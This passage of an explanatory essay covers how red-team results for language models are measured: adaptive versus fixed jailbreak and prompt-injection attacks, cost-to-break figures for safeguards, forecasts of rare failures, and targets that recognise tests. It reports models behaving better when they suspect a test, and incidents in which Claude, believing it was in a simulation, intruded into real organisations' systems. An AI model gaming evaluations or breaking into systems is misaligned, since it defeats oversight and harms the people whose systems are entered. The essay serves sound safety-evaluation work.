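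The judge's errors may have caused part of this increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. But after as many tries with another model, Olmo-3-7B, the same judge flagged answers to only 18% of requests. Its errors are therefore too rare to explain most of the 74%, unless it makes more mistakes with some models than with others.

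### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

Developers often test a model by replaying a saved list of attacks. This takes little effort, is repeatable, and shows whether an old weakness has come back, but it is a poor way to look for new ones. Nasr and colleagues point out that the lists usually contain attacks that worked on earlier models at the time of publication, and that developers have had time to prepare for them. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that a fixed list leaves out an attacker who can learn from each response where a defence holds and where it fails.

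*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests several defences against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, and against attackers that revise their injections after seeing the results. Some defences that stopped nearly all the fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against the adaptive ones. To save money, the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases per model, chosen because they were vulnerable, so the 50% probably overstates how often the defences would fail in general.

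*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for stronger models. Campaigns of 50,000 fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, while an automated search that revised its attacks succeeded 5.0% of the time against Fable 5 and 8.8% against its successor, Fable 5.1.

Fable 5 looks safer in this comparison partly because it refused more. It answered 56% of the matched attack prompts, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1. After the researchers adjusted for this, the attack success rates were much closer, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Refusals don't explain the whole difference, because one-shot persuasion attempts succeeded 0.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.6% against Fable 5.1, and that gap remained among the prompts both models answered.

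Even an adaptive attacker can give false reassurance if the target was trained against it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injections written by GPT-Red, then used GPT-Red again, in new environments, to measure that resistance. If GPT-Red never produces some type of attack, that type is missing from both the training and the test, so its success rate can approach zero while the target remains vulnerable. This happened in the experiment by Yun and colleagues, where a target trained on the old attacker's output still failed against almost a third of the new attacker's attempts.

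OpenAI also found new threats that could break existing models as it continued to scale up the training of its attackers. A clean result is more informative if the developer retrains the attacker against the finished model, or uses an attacker whose output the model has never trained on.

### Strategies that nobody found

When two attackers search separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

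In Anthropic's comparison of human and model attacks on its biology safeguards, people used 48 kinds of strategy and Anvil used 36, of which 30 were the same. People had therefore found 30/36, or 83%, of Anvil's strategies. If they also found 83% of all the strategies that exist, the total is

48 × 36 / 30 ≈ 58

The two sides found 54 strategies between them, so only about four would be left. This estimate is too low because it assumes that people are no more likely to find a strategy Anvil found than any other. Some strategies are obvious to everyone, Claude learned from text that people wrote, and researchers can give Anvil strategies to start from, all of which increase the overlap.

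Suppose there are 100 strategies, and each side has an 80% chance of finding each of the 50 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 50 obscure ones. On average, each side finds 45 strategies, 32.5 of which the other side also finds. The formula then gives a total of 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62. Together the two sides have found about 57, so the formula implies that about five are still missing, when the true number is more than 40.

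The estimate could also be too high if people and models specialised in different strategies, but the large overlap makes that less likely here. The figure of 58 is best read as a rough minimum. The calculation leaves out any strategy that neither side could ever think of.

### How much does it cost to break?

A red-team model that finds nothing might have found a flaw with more time or compute. Rather than stop at a fixed limit, developers can keep attacking a safeguard until it breaks and report how much effort that took. Testing laboratories rate safes similarly, by how many minutes a safe withstands a skilled attacker with tools.

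Anthropic did this for the classifiers that stop outsiders from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. It counted how many requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions had obtained a substantial leak. It also replayed fixed attacks and measured how often extraction succeeded in real traffic. 智东西 gives these figures for earlier and later versions of the safeguards:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
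|---|---|---|
| Requests for half of Anvil's sessions to succeed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests for half of Anvil's sessions to succeed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Fixed attacks that the classifiers missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

This is the best published attempt to check an automated red team against what happens outside the laboratory. All the measures improved, but by very different amounts. The share of fixed attacks that got through fell by 99%. If each of Anvil's requests had the same independent chance of working, the figures for Opus 5.5 imply that this chance fell by only 71%. A developer who only replayed the fixed attacks would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

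The fall measured in real traffic on Opus 5 was 56%, closer to Anvil's result than to the fixed attacks' result. Anthropic cautions that other protections it introduced in the same period may explain part of that fall. The zero for Fable 5.1 is itself a case of finding nothing, and how informative it is depends on how many people tried. If there were 300 independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

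Measuring how many requests it takes to break a model lets developers compare that number with how many an attacker could make. At one request per second, a rate human experts managed with scripts, 9,003 requests take two and a half hours, which would hardly deter a determined criminal. But if the company closed an account after 50 suspicious requests, the same attack would need about 180 accounts. Slowing an attacker down therefore helps most when somebody is watching for repeated attempts.

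The measurement needs a baseline because some of the effort goes into the task itself rather than into getting past the safeguard. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Anvil needed 100 to 1,000 messages for most tasks with the safeguards off, and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. In the most extreme case, the safeguards made an attack 28 times as expensive.

The typical number of requests an attacker needs can also mislead, since some attackers get lucky. If every request had an equal chance of working, one session in ten would succeed on Opus 5.5 within about 1,370 requests. An attack may also need to be discovered only once. Anvil found three universal jailbreaks for the biology safeguards, and once someone publishes such a method, others can use it with very little effort. A stronger attacker might need far fewer requests, so the figure applies only to the attacker used to measure it.

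### Forecasting rare failures

A company may test a model on thousands of requests and then release it to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. They estimated the probability that each request would lead to a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did. Even if every answer in the test is harmless, some requests are more likely to cause a failure than others, and researchers can use the highest probabilities to estimate how the risk grows with the number of requests.

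Suppose that the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of drawing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. With ten times as many requests, the exponent fell from 6 to 4, or by a third. The researchers found that this pattern often continues. If it does here, the exponent falls to about 2.7 for the worst request in 10,000, a 0.2% chance, and to about 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, a 1.7% chance. In practice, they convert the ten highest risks to a scale on which this pattern is a straight line, then fit a line to them.

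The method was tested mainly on Claude models that are now old, with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Its forecasts of the worst request's risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous kind of mistake, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the risks followed a bell curve on the same scale.

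The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as the test, and the later requests came from the same source as the earlier ones. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers that adapt, though they acknowledge that real adversaries may do so.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later applied the method to real users' prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models tested. The paper explains that this can happen when the test lacks a rare kind of request. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to fail, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion users' prompts will contain about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, so drawing it more carefully won't correct the forecast.

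Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the model so that its risk on ordinary prompts better predicts its worst failures. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. The improvement on toxic prompts was much smaller. This may help developers who can retrain the model, but it doesn't improve forecasts for a model they have already released.

Other methods make rare failures common enough to count. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the copy gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, they count each occurrence as a thousandth of one. With 500 answers from the copy, they could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 answers from the original would usually contain no failures. The method requires access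 to the model's internal activity, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. The researchers also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the risk of a request by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is little evidence that another is safe.

An ordinary red-team search can't supply such probabilities, because it seeks out inputs that cause failures. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, keep track of the probability as they search. They start with random prompts, keep, say, the 10% that produce the most severe behaviour, generate similar prompts and repeat. After three rounds, the remaining prompts represent 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, of the original range. The researchers' estimates varied a lot depending on how they generated the prompts, and they warn against reading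 the estimates as failure rates among real users.

### When the target recognises the test

All these calculations assume that the target behaves the same way in a test as with real users. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Suppose that a target recognises 90% of 3,000 test scenarios as tests and behaves well in all 3,000, so the attacker finds nothing. Only the 300 scenarios it didn't recognise show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the upper limit on its failure rate in that situation is 3/300, or 1%. A developer who counted all 3,000 would wrongly put the limit at 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the target recognised every scenario, the developer would learn nothing about its behaviour in ordinary use, and running more of the same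 scenarios wouldn't help.

This is probably a bigger problem in tests for deception or hidden goals than in tests for prompt injection, where a target may fail because it can't tell a malicious instruction from a legitimate one. But adversarial training could make the problem worse in both cases. A model trained against thousands of simulated attacks may learn to recognize simulated attacks, and be less careful with a real email that doesn't resemble them.

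A model's belief that it is in a test can also make it behave worse. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A model that breaks into what it believes is a practice target might not do so if it knew the target was real. Some faults that a red team provokes in artificial scenarios may therefore not occur in ordinary use, although the organisations whose systems Claude entered suffered a real intrusion.

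Developers can look for remarks about tests in the target's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also make the attacker's invented scenes more realistic, or test on prompts that resemble real use. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI has estimated failure rates with such prompts, and that the estimates become imprecise when failures are very rare. A developer could compare how often the target fails in realistic conversations and in the invented scenes, for failures common enough to measure in both. If the target behaves much better in the invented scenes, finding no rarer failures there is weak evidence that the target would avoid them in real use.
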